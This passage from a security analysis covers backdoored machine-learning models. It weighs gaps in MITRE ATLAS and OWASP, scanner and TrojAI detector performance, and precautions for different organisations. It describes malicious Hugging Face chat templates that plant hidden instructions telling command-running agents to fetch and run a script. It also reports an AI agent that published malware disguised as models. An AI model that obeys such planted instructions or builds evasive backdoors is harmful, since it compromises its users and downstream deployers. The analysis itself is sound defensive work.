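The general poisoning entries in ATLAS cover reasonably well how an attacker could plant a backdoor in such a robot, whether through demonstrations, rewards or the weights of a downloaded model. A backdoor planted in these ways may not need a separate technique under the test MITRE applies to new ATT&CK entries, because a company deploying the robot would protect its data and check its suppliers much as it would against other poisoning attacks.

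The entries are less useful for planning tests. A team that read them might check the robot's decisions one image at a time, as it would with a classifier. It would miss harm that builds up over many steps, as it does with BadVLA. The team needs to run whole tasks and vary the objects in the room, their condition and the robot's starting pose. It can't try every object, so it also needs limits on the robot's force, speed and reach that don't depend on the model.

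The entry Insert Backdoor Trigger best fits a cup on a table used as a trigger, but it is labeled as predictive AI, so a team using OpenVLA, which is built on a language model, could overlook it. Because of that language model, a robot running OpenVLA arguably falls within the scope of OWASP's language-model list, but the list's poisoning heading is too broad to suggest a test with physical objects.

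MITRE could fix much of this without adding a new technique, by extending Insert Backdoor Trigger to generative models and including the robot-arm experiment as a case study. Security teams would learn from the case study that a trigger can be an ordinary object, and that a robot can pass its usual tests and still carry out an attacker's task.

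## Field evidence: what has been found outside the laboratory

Attackers have used one kind of model backdoor in the real world, the malicious chat template. In November 2026 a security researcher reported three models on Hugging Face whose templates responded to a trigger phrase. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a real attack using a backdoor in a model's weights, architecture or compiler, or one activated by compression or merging. But most searches have looked for malicious code in model files, and such searches would miss these backdoors.

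### Malicious chat templates on Hugging Face

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads, but one person can download a file several times, and a download doesn't show that anybody ran the malicious program.

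In three of the models, the template checks the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if it finds the phrase, inserts a fake system instruction telling any agent that can run commands to download and execute a script. The user never sees this text in the chat window. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), the trigger is a common way to begin a question. Ordinary tests would therefore probably activate the backdoor, but to notice it, a tester would have to watch what the agent does as well as what it writes.

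The other two models have no trigger. Their publisher hid a Windows remote-control program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. On 26 November the publisher changed both templates so that each model would begin every answer with a command that unpacks the program. Copies from before that date contain the program but not the altered template. These two models account for 1,946 of the downloads.

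Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. An identical copy of one file was still available that day from Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads.

The July 2026 release of ATLAS rates malicious templates as Demonstrated. The three triggered models seem to justify the higher level, Realized.

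Researchers had already shown that such a file could get past Hugging Face's checks. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that they uploaded poisoned test models, which they later removed. The site's scanners looked for known malware, unsafe code loading, file format problems and vulnerable binaries. The scanners did not flag a backdoored Phi-4 model, because a template is plain text and none of them was designed to evaluate the instructions in it.

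### What hub scanners look for

Hugging Face is the only major model-sharing site with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). One of them is Guardian, made by the security company Protect AI. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

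Guardian treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the publisher intended, so its count of unsafe models isn't a count of malicious ones. Most of its checks concern code or file access. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 (under 1%) that used functions able to run arbitrary code.

Code scanners flag some harmless files and miss some malicious ones. JFrog, a security company with a competing product, points to a harmless test file that scanners marked unsafe even though its filename indicates that any detection is a false positive. ReversingLabs found two models containing malicious code that Hugging Face had not marked unsafe.

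Attackers who rely on malicious code don't need a working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published password-stealing programs disguised as models. One of these "models" had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Disguising malware this way is much easier than training a backdoor into a model, which may be one reason malicious code turns up more often than backdoors do.

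Even a perfect code scanner would miss most backdoors, because it doesn't test the model's outputs. It would mark the backdoored stop-sign detector from BadNets as safe if the file contained no suspicious code.

### The PAIT flags for architectural backdoors

Guardian also has two rules for architectural backdoors, PAIT-ONNX-200 for ONNX models and PAIT-TF-200 for models in TensorFlow's SavedModel format. Childress and colleagues cite Guardian's results as real-world evidence of such backdoors, and in their introduction they attribute all 352,000 issues to suspicious structures of this type. But Protect AI's total covers every kind of issue, and the company gives no separate figure for architectural backdoors.

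The two codes are detection rules, not reports of attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, which explains them, says an architectural backdoor is typically a parallel path from a model's input to its output. Its example is an imaginary bank where someone has altered the cheque-reading model. It names no real malicious model, and for further reading it recommends the academic paper that introduced the checkerboard backdoor.

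Records for individual models add little. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* shows that in July 2026 the ONNX rule flagged a model published under NVIDIA's account. The rule had also flagged two other models, ppo-Pyramids and ppo-SnowballTarget, in October 2024. All three records give the verdict "Suspicious" but no trigger, test of the suspected branch or evidence of malice.

Some of these flags are probably false alarms. Pyramids, SnowballTarget and SoccerTwos (the example Childress and colleagues name) are all practice games from the same toolkit, Unity's ML-Agents. Many people use it to learn reinforcement learning and share the agents they train. A quirk in how the toolkit saves models would explain the flags more simply than several attackers each choosing a practice game, though this is only an inference from the names.

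The rule would be unreliable even without such quirks. Many ordinary networks have connections that skip layers, so an unusual path doesn't prove a model has a backdoor. The rule can also miss backdoors, such as the one Langford and colleagues built with no direct connection from input to output.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The best-funded search for backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". They also report that tests of TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems.

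How much this result means depends on how well the detectors work. To measure that, the programme built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran each team's detector on models the team had not seen. The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

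In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0. The test set had only 12 models, and every trigger in the backdoored ones worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst were roughly no better than guessing. An attacker might well accept an unreliable trigger, since a widely used model gives them many chances to use it.

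Weaker backdoors aren't always harder to find, though. In a round on question-answering models, a similar change lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

Reese and colleagues report two other problems that would matter on a public site:

- **Overfitting.** Many detectors worked well on the models they were tuned for and less well elsewhere. They were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect model.
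- **False alarms.** Clean models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that look like backdoors to a detector.

Detection was easier when the suspect model was a fine-tuned copy of a known original, because detectors could look for unusual changes. Many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned copies of known originals.

TrojAI's results can't show whether architectural backdoors are in use, because its researchers built the test models themselves. They also left architectural backdoors out, reasoning that a buyer could find one fairly easily by comparing the model with its published design. Childress and colleagues say that round 15 of the programme contained structural backdoors, but the final report identifies round 15 as the question-answering round.

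### How well recent scanners perform

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that looks for likely triggers, unusual internal activity and suspicious outputs. It can work without a clean copy of the model. These were its verdicts on 22 models:

| Verdict | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 4 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 1 | 17 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 |

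Every model the scanner labelled "backdoored" did have a backdoor, but the label "suspicious" was almost uninformative because every clean model received it. The sample is also too small to give reliable error rates. The scanner caught four of the five backdoors, which is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. It labelled none of the 17 clean models "backdoored", which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 16%. Tanveer also used these 22 models while developing the scanner, so it may do worse on new ones.

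This test used only backdoors that researchers had planted, as did the tests of Microsoft's scanner and the scanner by Haselhorst and colleagues. None of the three tests measured how many of a real attacker's backdoors a scanner would catch.

### What a scan with no detections can show

Suppose a team scans 10,000 models with a detector that catches 20% of backdoors, and it flags none of them. Let p be the share of models that have a backdoor. The chance that the detector catches a backdoor in a randomly chosen model is 0.2 × p, so the chance that it finds nothing in 10,000 models is at most

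(1 − 0.2p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

0.2p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

p ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%

If more than 0.15% of models had backdoors, a scan like this would flag at least one of them more than 95% of the time. About 15 of the 10,000 models could still have backdoors. At the same rate, about 4,900 of the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face would have them.

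The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The 10,000 models are a random sample of the models the team cares about. A sample of the most popular models would say little about obscure ones.
- Catching one backdoor doesn't affect the chance of catching another. This would be false if one attacker had uploaded hundreds of copies of the same model, because the detector would probably catch all of them or none.
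- The 20% catch rate applies to the backdoors that real attackers use.

The third assumption is the hardest to justify, and the bound changes greatly with the catch rate:

| Share of backdoors the detector catches | 95% upper bound after 10,000 models and no flags |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 0% | No limit |

With a catch rate of zero, the scan would find nothing even if every model had a backdoor. An average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose a detector catches 40% of ordinary backdoors and none of those that activate after a model is compressed. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it would average 20%, but the 0.15% bound wouldn't apply to the compression backdoors.

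### The evidence for each attack

If nobody has looked for an attack method in a way that could have found it, a lack of known cases is not evidence that attackers aren't using it.

| Attack | Found in use? | Could the searches have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Yes, in November 2026 | Yes, because the template is readable text |
| Backdoor in the weights | No confirmed case | Sometimes, with detectors like TrojAI's |
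| Backdoor in the architecture | Unconfirmed flags only | Sometimes, if it creates an unusual path |
| Malicious compiler | No confirmed case | No, because the backdoor isn't in the published model |
| Activated by compression, merging or fine-tuning | No confirmed case | Unlikely, because it is dormant in the uploaded file |
| Provably undetectable | No confirmed case | No, if the proof's assumptions hold |
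| Reinforcement-learning agent or robot | Unconfirmed flags on game-playing agents | Rarely, because most scans don't test behaviour over time |

Chat template attacks are the only ones with good evidence about how common they are. Düzgün's scan covered every public repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, or about 1.5 per million. Such attacks therefore seem to have been rare there in late November, although the scan may have missed subtler templates, such as one that only biased the model's answers.

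IARPA's search is weak evidence against widespread use of the kinds of weight backdoors its detectors can recognise. It is much weaker evidence against a single backdoor aimed at one company, because the attacker might never upload it to a public site.

There is no evidence that attacks using compilers or activation steps have occurred outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues found natural triggers in public models, but these are not evidence of an attack because nobody had planted them.

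The incident records in ATLAS include no model with a hidden trigger, and those that OWASP collected may not identify the cause. Insiders could also plant a backdoor without leaving anything for a public scan to find. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training. The report doesn't mention a hidden trigger, but the intern allegedly had the kind of access needed to plant one.

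## Whether defenders should act on attacks known only from research

Most organisations should take cheap precautions against backdoors that nobody has found in use, but shouldn't buy expensive defences against them. The best cheap precaution is to test the exact model they are about to deploy. This is worth doing even if no attacker ever tries these backdoors, because compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can also make it less safe by accident.

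### The case against acting

Attackers tend to use the easiest method that works. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given the attacks in research papers a low priority. Many of those attacks use gradients, which show how to change an input to push a model towards a wrong answer. In a 2023 poster on the same work, Apruzzese and colleagues show phishing pages that used simple, decades-old tricks and that a commercial detector handled poorly.

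Attackers have many options besides backdooring a model. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 3,127 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in graphics processors and other AI hardware, 1,624 in machine-learning frameworks and 1,243 in language-model tools, with some in more than one group. Attackers can also use plugins, since one malicious plugin in a shared registry can reach every AI agent that automatically installs plugins from it, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). An attacker who can steal a company's data that way has little reason to build a backdoored model and hope the company downloads it.

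Surveys by security vendors also suggest that companies worry more about other problems than about backdoors. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report*, 15% of respondents reported a security incident involving generative AI in the past year, most often prompt injection, leaked data or biased output. In Darktrace's *Chapter 1: The Attack Surface*, 61% of respondents were concerned about exposing sensitive data, 34% about attacks on a model's integrity, such as poisoning, and 23% about the supply chain for AI components. Respondents' concern doesn't show that attacks are happening, and both companies sell security products. But a security chief with a fixed budget could reasonably start with data leaks.

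Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), turn this into a calculation:

risk = probability of an attack × cost of the attack

They put the probability of a poisoning attack on an average company at about zero, and they count backdoors as a kind of poisoning. By that estimate, the risk is close to zero even if a successful attack would be very damaging. They also point out that an attacker with deep access usually has easier options. For example, someone who could secretly alter a patient's scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the patient's record.

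Defences can also do more harm than good. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks that always succeed. Raff and colleagues calculate that a hardened model that stopped all the attacks would have to be at least 94.05% accurate on ordinary inputs to be worth using, assuming every error does equal harm. If hardening lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point, it would be better to accept the attacks. This calculation leaves out the cost of training the hardened model, which they say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary one.

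Catalogs also have limited room for speculative attacks, because each entry takes up defenders' time. The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 101 techniques. A team that spent an hour on each would need about two and a half working weeks. Ten more entries for attacks known only from research would add more than a day, leaving the team less time for attacks that criminals already use.

### Where that case is weaker

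Raff and colleagues' estimate assumes that the attacker tampers with the victim's training data. Their main proposed fix is to sign each labelled example digitally, so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Neither suits the company in our example, which downloads a finished model, because an attacker who publishes that model doesn't need access to the company's data. The attacker also already knows everything about the model, knowledge that Raff and colleagues considered too expensive for most attackers to obtain.

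In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. Only 4.7% said that outsiders could access both their training data and the inputs to the finished model. An attacker needs both for a classic poisoning backdoor. But 48.1% said they fine-tuned models from third parties, so about ten times as many respondents were exposed to a backdoored download as to direct poisoning of their own data.

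The survey by Grosse and colleagues also supports part of the sceptics' case. Of 32 backdoor papers they considered, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and few respondents drew that share of their data from public sources. The survey is from 2023, and most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America. It also left out people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about organisations that use models through an API (a connection to a model running on the provider's computers).

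The near-zero probability is also a judgement that nobody has been able to check. Apruzzese and colleagues concede on their poster that real attackers may use gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". Backdoors are even harder to rule out, because most scans of public models couldn't have found the kinds that activate later. Defenders therefore shouldn't rely on any precise figure for how rare such attacks are, although this doesn't show that they are common.

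A cheap precaution doesn't need a precise figure. Suppose a successful backdoor would cost a company $1 million and a precaution would prevent half of such attacks. The precaution pays for itself if

yearly chance of an attack × $1,000,000 × 0.5 > yearly cost of the precaution

An extra round of tests that costs $2,000 a year is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.4%, while a $200,000 retraining programme is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%. The dollar figures are invented, but the hundredfold difference in cost shows why the argument against hardened models doesn't apply to simple tests.

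The tests also catch safety problems that no attacker caused. Egashira and colleagues found that pruning made even an unattacked model less safe, and Gloaguen and colleagues found the same for fine-tuning on harmless data. A company therefore benefits from repeating its safety tests after these steps, even if the chance of an attack is zero.

Waiting for the first confirmed incident is also risky, because a published model is hard to recall. Cornelißen reported that an identical copy of one malicious GGUF file was still available from Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original. Other people may also have merged or compressed a model before anyone discovers the backdoor, and their versions will have different names and checksums. MITRE recommends keeping an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a system, partly so that an organisation can respond quickly to reported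 problems. Keeping this list from the start is easier than reconstructing it after an incident.

Some arguments for acting overstate the evidence. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls backdoored models a growing and under-recognised threat, but its case studies mostly concern malicious code, prompt injection and hijacked software packages. TrendAI also recommends its own security platform. Still, its basic advice to treat every downloaded model as untrusted, test how it behaves and run it in isolation is sensible.

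### Whether attackers still need special skills

Building one of these backdoors used to require someone who understood the research and could write the training code. Published code has already made it easier. ATLAS has an entry for attackers obtaining existing implementations of AI attacks, and MITRE rates this technique Realized. According to the entry, researchers often publish their code so that others can reproduce their work.

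The computing can also be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites one project that removed a language model's safety training for less than $200, and another that did so with 100 malicious examples and about an hour on one graphics processor. Those attacks made models misbehave openly. Hiding the behaviour until somebody compresses the model takes more work, but much of it is programming.

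AI agents can now complete long software tasks, so attackers need much less programming skill than they did when Apruzzese and colleagues made their argument in 2022. An attacker could ask an agent to adapt published code to a new model, run the training, and check the result in several compression formats. The agent might refuse or fail, but the attacker could try again or use an open model without safeguards.

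Even if AI agents make backdoors easier to build, attackers may not switch to them, because agents make simpler attacks easier too. One agent, for example, published password-stealing programs disguised as models on Hugging Face. If agents reduce the effort of every method by the same proportion, the easiest method will still be the easiest. An attacker using a backdoor also has to persuade the right victim to choose the model and, for some attacks, to compress or merge it in a suitable way. Agents can upload many models, but they can't easily give them the reputation of a well-known publisher.

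The change probably matters most for attackers who already have a reason to prefer a backdoor, such as those who want long-term access to a company with well-protected networks. They may no longer need a machine-learning specialist. Defenders can also use agents, for instance to write tests and run them after every change to a model.

### A test for which gaps matter

One way to decide which omissions from a catalog matter is to ask whether the missing attack defeats a protective measure that the catalog's editors already recommend. An attack does this if a team can apply the measure correctly, conclude that the model is safe, and still deploy a working backdoor.

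MITRE recommends several relevant controls in ATLAS:

- **Provenance checks** confirm where a file came from and that nobody has changed it. MITRE lists code signing as a mitigation for poisoned models because a signature shows that nobody has altered the model since the publisher signed it. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model too.
- **File scanning** looks for dangerous code. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* makes the same distinction about SafeTensors, a file format designed to prevent code from running when a user loads a model: the format does nothing about a model that behaves maliciously.
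- **Testing before deployment** includes checking for backdoor triggers. In one note, MITRE tells readers to "ensure" that acquired models do not respond to triggers, which no test can do. Elsewhere it says more accurately that testing can help increase confidence.
- **Retraining** appears in ATLAS as a way to correct failures in a generative model. MITRE doesn't present it as a cure for backdoors, but a team could easily assume that it is one.
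- **Runtime limits** restrict what a model can do once it is in use. They include narrow permissions, human approval of important actions, and checks on the model's outputs by separate software.

This advice is fairly standard. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also recommends checksums or signatures, tools that look for backdoors, and tests in an isolated environment.

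The table below shows how well these controls work against each attack. It assumes that the attacker published the model or, in the malicious-compiler row, supplied the compiler. "Testing the download" means running ordinary tests before the user changes the model.

| Attack | Provenance checks | File scanning | Testing the download | Retraining on clean data | Runtime limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
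| Poisoned data or edited weights | Fail | Fails | Fails if there is a trigger | Sometimes works | Help |
| Architecture | Fail | Sometimes works | Fails if there is a trigger | Fails | Help, but not against leaks between users |
| Chat template | Fail | Works if the scanner reads templates | Works only if the trigger is common | Fails | Help |
| Malicious compiler | Catch only a counterfeit compiler | Fails | Fails | Fails | Help |
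| Weights that exploit an honest compiler | Fail | Fails | Fails | Mostly works | Help |
| Activated by compression | Fail | Fails | Fails | Depends on the training examples | Help |
| Activated by merging | Fail | Fails | Mostly fails | Unclear | Help |
| Activated by fine-tuning | Fail | Fails | Fails | Can activate the backdoor | Help |
| Trained to survive safety training | Fail | Fails | Fails if there is a trigger | Sometimes works | Help |
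| Provably undetectable | Fail | Fails | Fails | Fails for some designs | Help |
| Reinforcement-learning agent or robot | Fail | Fails | Fails if there is a trigger | Works partly | Limit force and speed, but may allow the wrong task |

Runtime limits are the only control that helps in every row, because they don't depend on where the attacker hid the backdoor. They work best against harmful actions, such as sending a file or running a command, and are much weaker against wrong answers that the model has permission to give, such as approving a bad loan. They also don't stop the architectural backdoor by Küchler and colleagues, which leaks one user's data in an ordinary answer to another user.

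The criterion is too broad to be useful if taken literally. Every attack in the table defeats at least one control, but so does the BadNets attack from 2017, which ATLAS already covers. If a test fails against a backdoor the team knows about, the team gains little from learning that it also fails against another.

A gap in a threat catalog matters if the missing attack defeats a control that would otherwise have worked, and if the defending team could respond differently once it knew about the attack.

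Compression, merging and fine-tuning meet this standard. They can hide behaviour that a few ordinary tests of the downloaded model would otherwise reveal, and a team that knew this could test the final version instead. Fine-tuning is especially worth including because a team might fine-tune a suspect model hoping to make it safer.

**Compiler attacks** meet this standard for similar reasons. A team that knew about them would test the compiled program and check where its compiler came from.

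**Architectural backdoors** meet the criterion on one point, even though ATLAS names the attack. A team that relied on the ATLAS entry might pay for retraining instead of replacing the architecture.

Knowing about provably undetectable backdoors doesn't change what defenders should do. Ordinary tests already miss a well-chosen trigger, and the sensible response in either case is to limit what the model can do. The case for acting on backdoor attacks against robots is stronger, because a team that knew about them might change how it tests, though not how it checks its suppliers.

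The criterion can help MITRE decide which missing sentence would change what a reader does. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do, so a security team still has to work out whether a precaution is worth taking.

### A firm that uses a model only through an API

For example, a law firm that uses a provider's model to summarise contracts never handles the model's weights, architecture, template or compiler, so it can leave the checks on them to the provider. It doesn't need a process for backdoors that involve model compression or merging.

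The firm isn't immune to these attacks, since the provider might compress a model or change how it runs without saying so. One precaution that takes little effort is to keep perhaps fifty real tasks with known good answers and rerun them regularly and whenever the provider announces a new version. This will mostly catch ordinary faults, but it would also catch a backdoor that affects many requests.

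The firm should also limit what the model can do. It could give the model read-only access to the contracts it needs and have a lawyer approve anything that leaves the firm. MITRE suggests requiring more human approval for actions with greater consequences, so nobody has to approve each summary. If the firm lets an agent install plugins, it should address the risks from those plugins before the risk of backdoors in the model.

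The firm cannot conclusively test whether the provider's model has a hidden trigger. It can ask whether the provider tests the version it serves, but it will have to rely on the answer. If the firm fine-tunes the model on its own documents, it also needs to control who can add to them.

### A company that compresses and merges open models

The company in our example is the most exposed of the three to the attacks that catalogs barely mention. It downloads a model to answer customer emails. Suppose it now merges that model with another, fine-tunes the result and compresses it. It can ignore attacks on robots and reinforcement-learning agents. It also doesn't need to treat the cryptographic constructions as a separate problem, because it has no special test to run for them.

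The company's most useful step is to run its accuracy, security and safety tests on the final compressed file, using the same software and type of processor that will answer the emails. If money is tight, it can skip the tests after merging and fine-tuning, because only the final version will reach customers. Those earlier tests would mainly show which step caused a problem. Once the final version passes, the company should record that file's checksum and deploy only that file. If someone later changes the compression settings to save memory, the old results no longer apply.

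A few other steps cost little:

- Load the weights into the original developer's architecture, if one is available.
- Replace the chat template with the original developer's, or have somebody read it.
- Keep a record of every model, adapter, dataset and compiler that went into the final version.

The company shouldn't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats a base model whose backdoor survives clean fine-tuning as one of three main ways to compromise an AI agent. The experiments on safety training also gave very mixed results.

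Even with all these steps, the company can't rule out a backdoor triggered by one unusual phrase in a customer's email. It can limit the damage by giving the model few permissions. If the model only drafts replies for staff to send, it could still write something harmful, but they would have a chance to notice.

### A company that runs robots

Some attacks on language models are less of a threat to a warehouse company that uses robot arms. If each robot runs its own copy of the model, leaks between users' requests don't matter. If the company never merges models, it can ignore merging attacks. It can't as easily ignore attacks that use compression or compilers, because it may need to compress and compile a model to run it on a robot's own computer.

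The cheapest useful test is to run complete tasks on a real robot arm, using the deployed version of the model, while moving or replacing nearby objects. Testing in a simulator, or testing the model before compression, could miss a fault that appears only on the robot. The company should include objects that staff might leave in view, such as cups, since researchers have used a cup as a trigger.

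MITRE's advice to combine independent sensors is most useful here if a separate safety system reads one of them and can stop the arm when a person comes too close. A system outside the model should also enforce limits on the arm's force, speed and reach.

The company can't test every object in every position, so it can never rule out a trigger. The physical limits should prevent the worst injuries, but they won't stop an arm from putting a package on the wrong shelf at a safe speed. The company would need a separate stock check to catch that.

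### What catalogs could change

MITRE could give each missing attack its own ATLAS entry. Each entry would have a number to cite in red-team exercises, audits and incident reports, and MITRE could raise its maturity level as evidence appears. But separate entries for compression, pruning, merging, fine-tuning and each kind of rounding attack would repeat almost the same advice. They would also start at a low maturity level, so some teams would filter them out.

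Notes on existing entries would be cheaper and would reach more readers. MITRE already works this way in ATT&CK, where it says that it uses many contributions to strengthen existing entries. A few sentences would fix most of the gaps that meet the narrower criterion:

| ATLAS entry | Useful addition |
|---|---|
| Validate AI Model | Test the final version after compression, merging, fine-tuning and compilation. A model that passes may still have a backdoor. |
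| Code Signing | A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest. |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | The backdoor can survive retraining, so replace the architecture. |
| AI Software | A malicious compiler can add a backdoor to a clean model. |

An attack described only in a note is hard to count or track. If a company discovered a compression backdoor next year, it would have to report it under a general heading, and other companies might not notice that the attack was new. This seems to justify adding one new sub-technique, in addition to the notes, for models that become harmful after a user compresses, merges or fine-tunes them.

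The remaining material is better left to research surveys such as NIST's. A security team doesn't need an ATLAS entry on lattice problems, or on a backdoor that makes a model fail on one picture when it runs on one type of graphics processor. Designers of backdoor scanners need these details and have more reason to read a survey.

OWASP has less to change because its ten headings are already broad enough. It could add one example under Supply Chain, in which a developer tests a downloaded model, compresses it on a trusted machine and unknowingly deploys a model with a backdoor.
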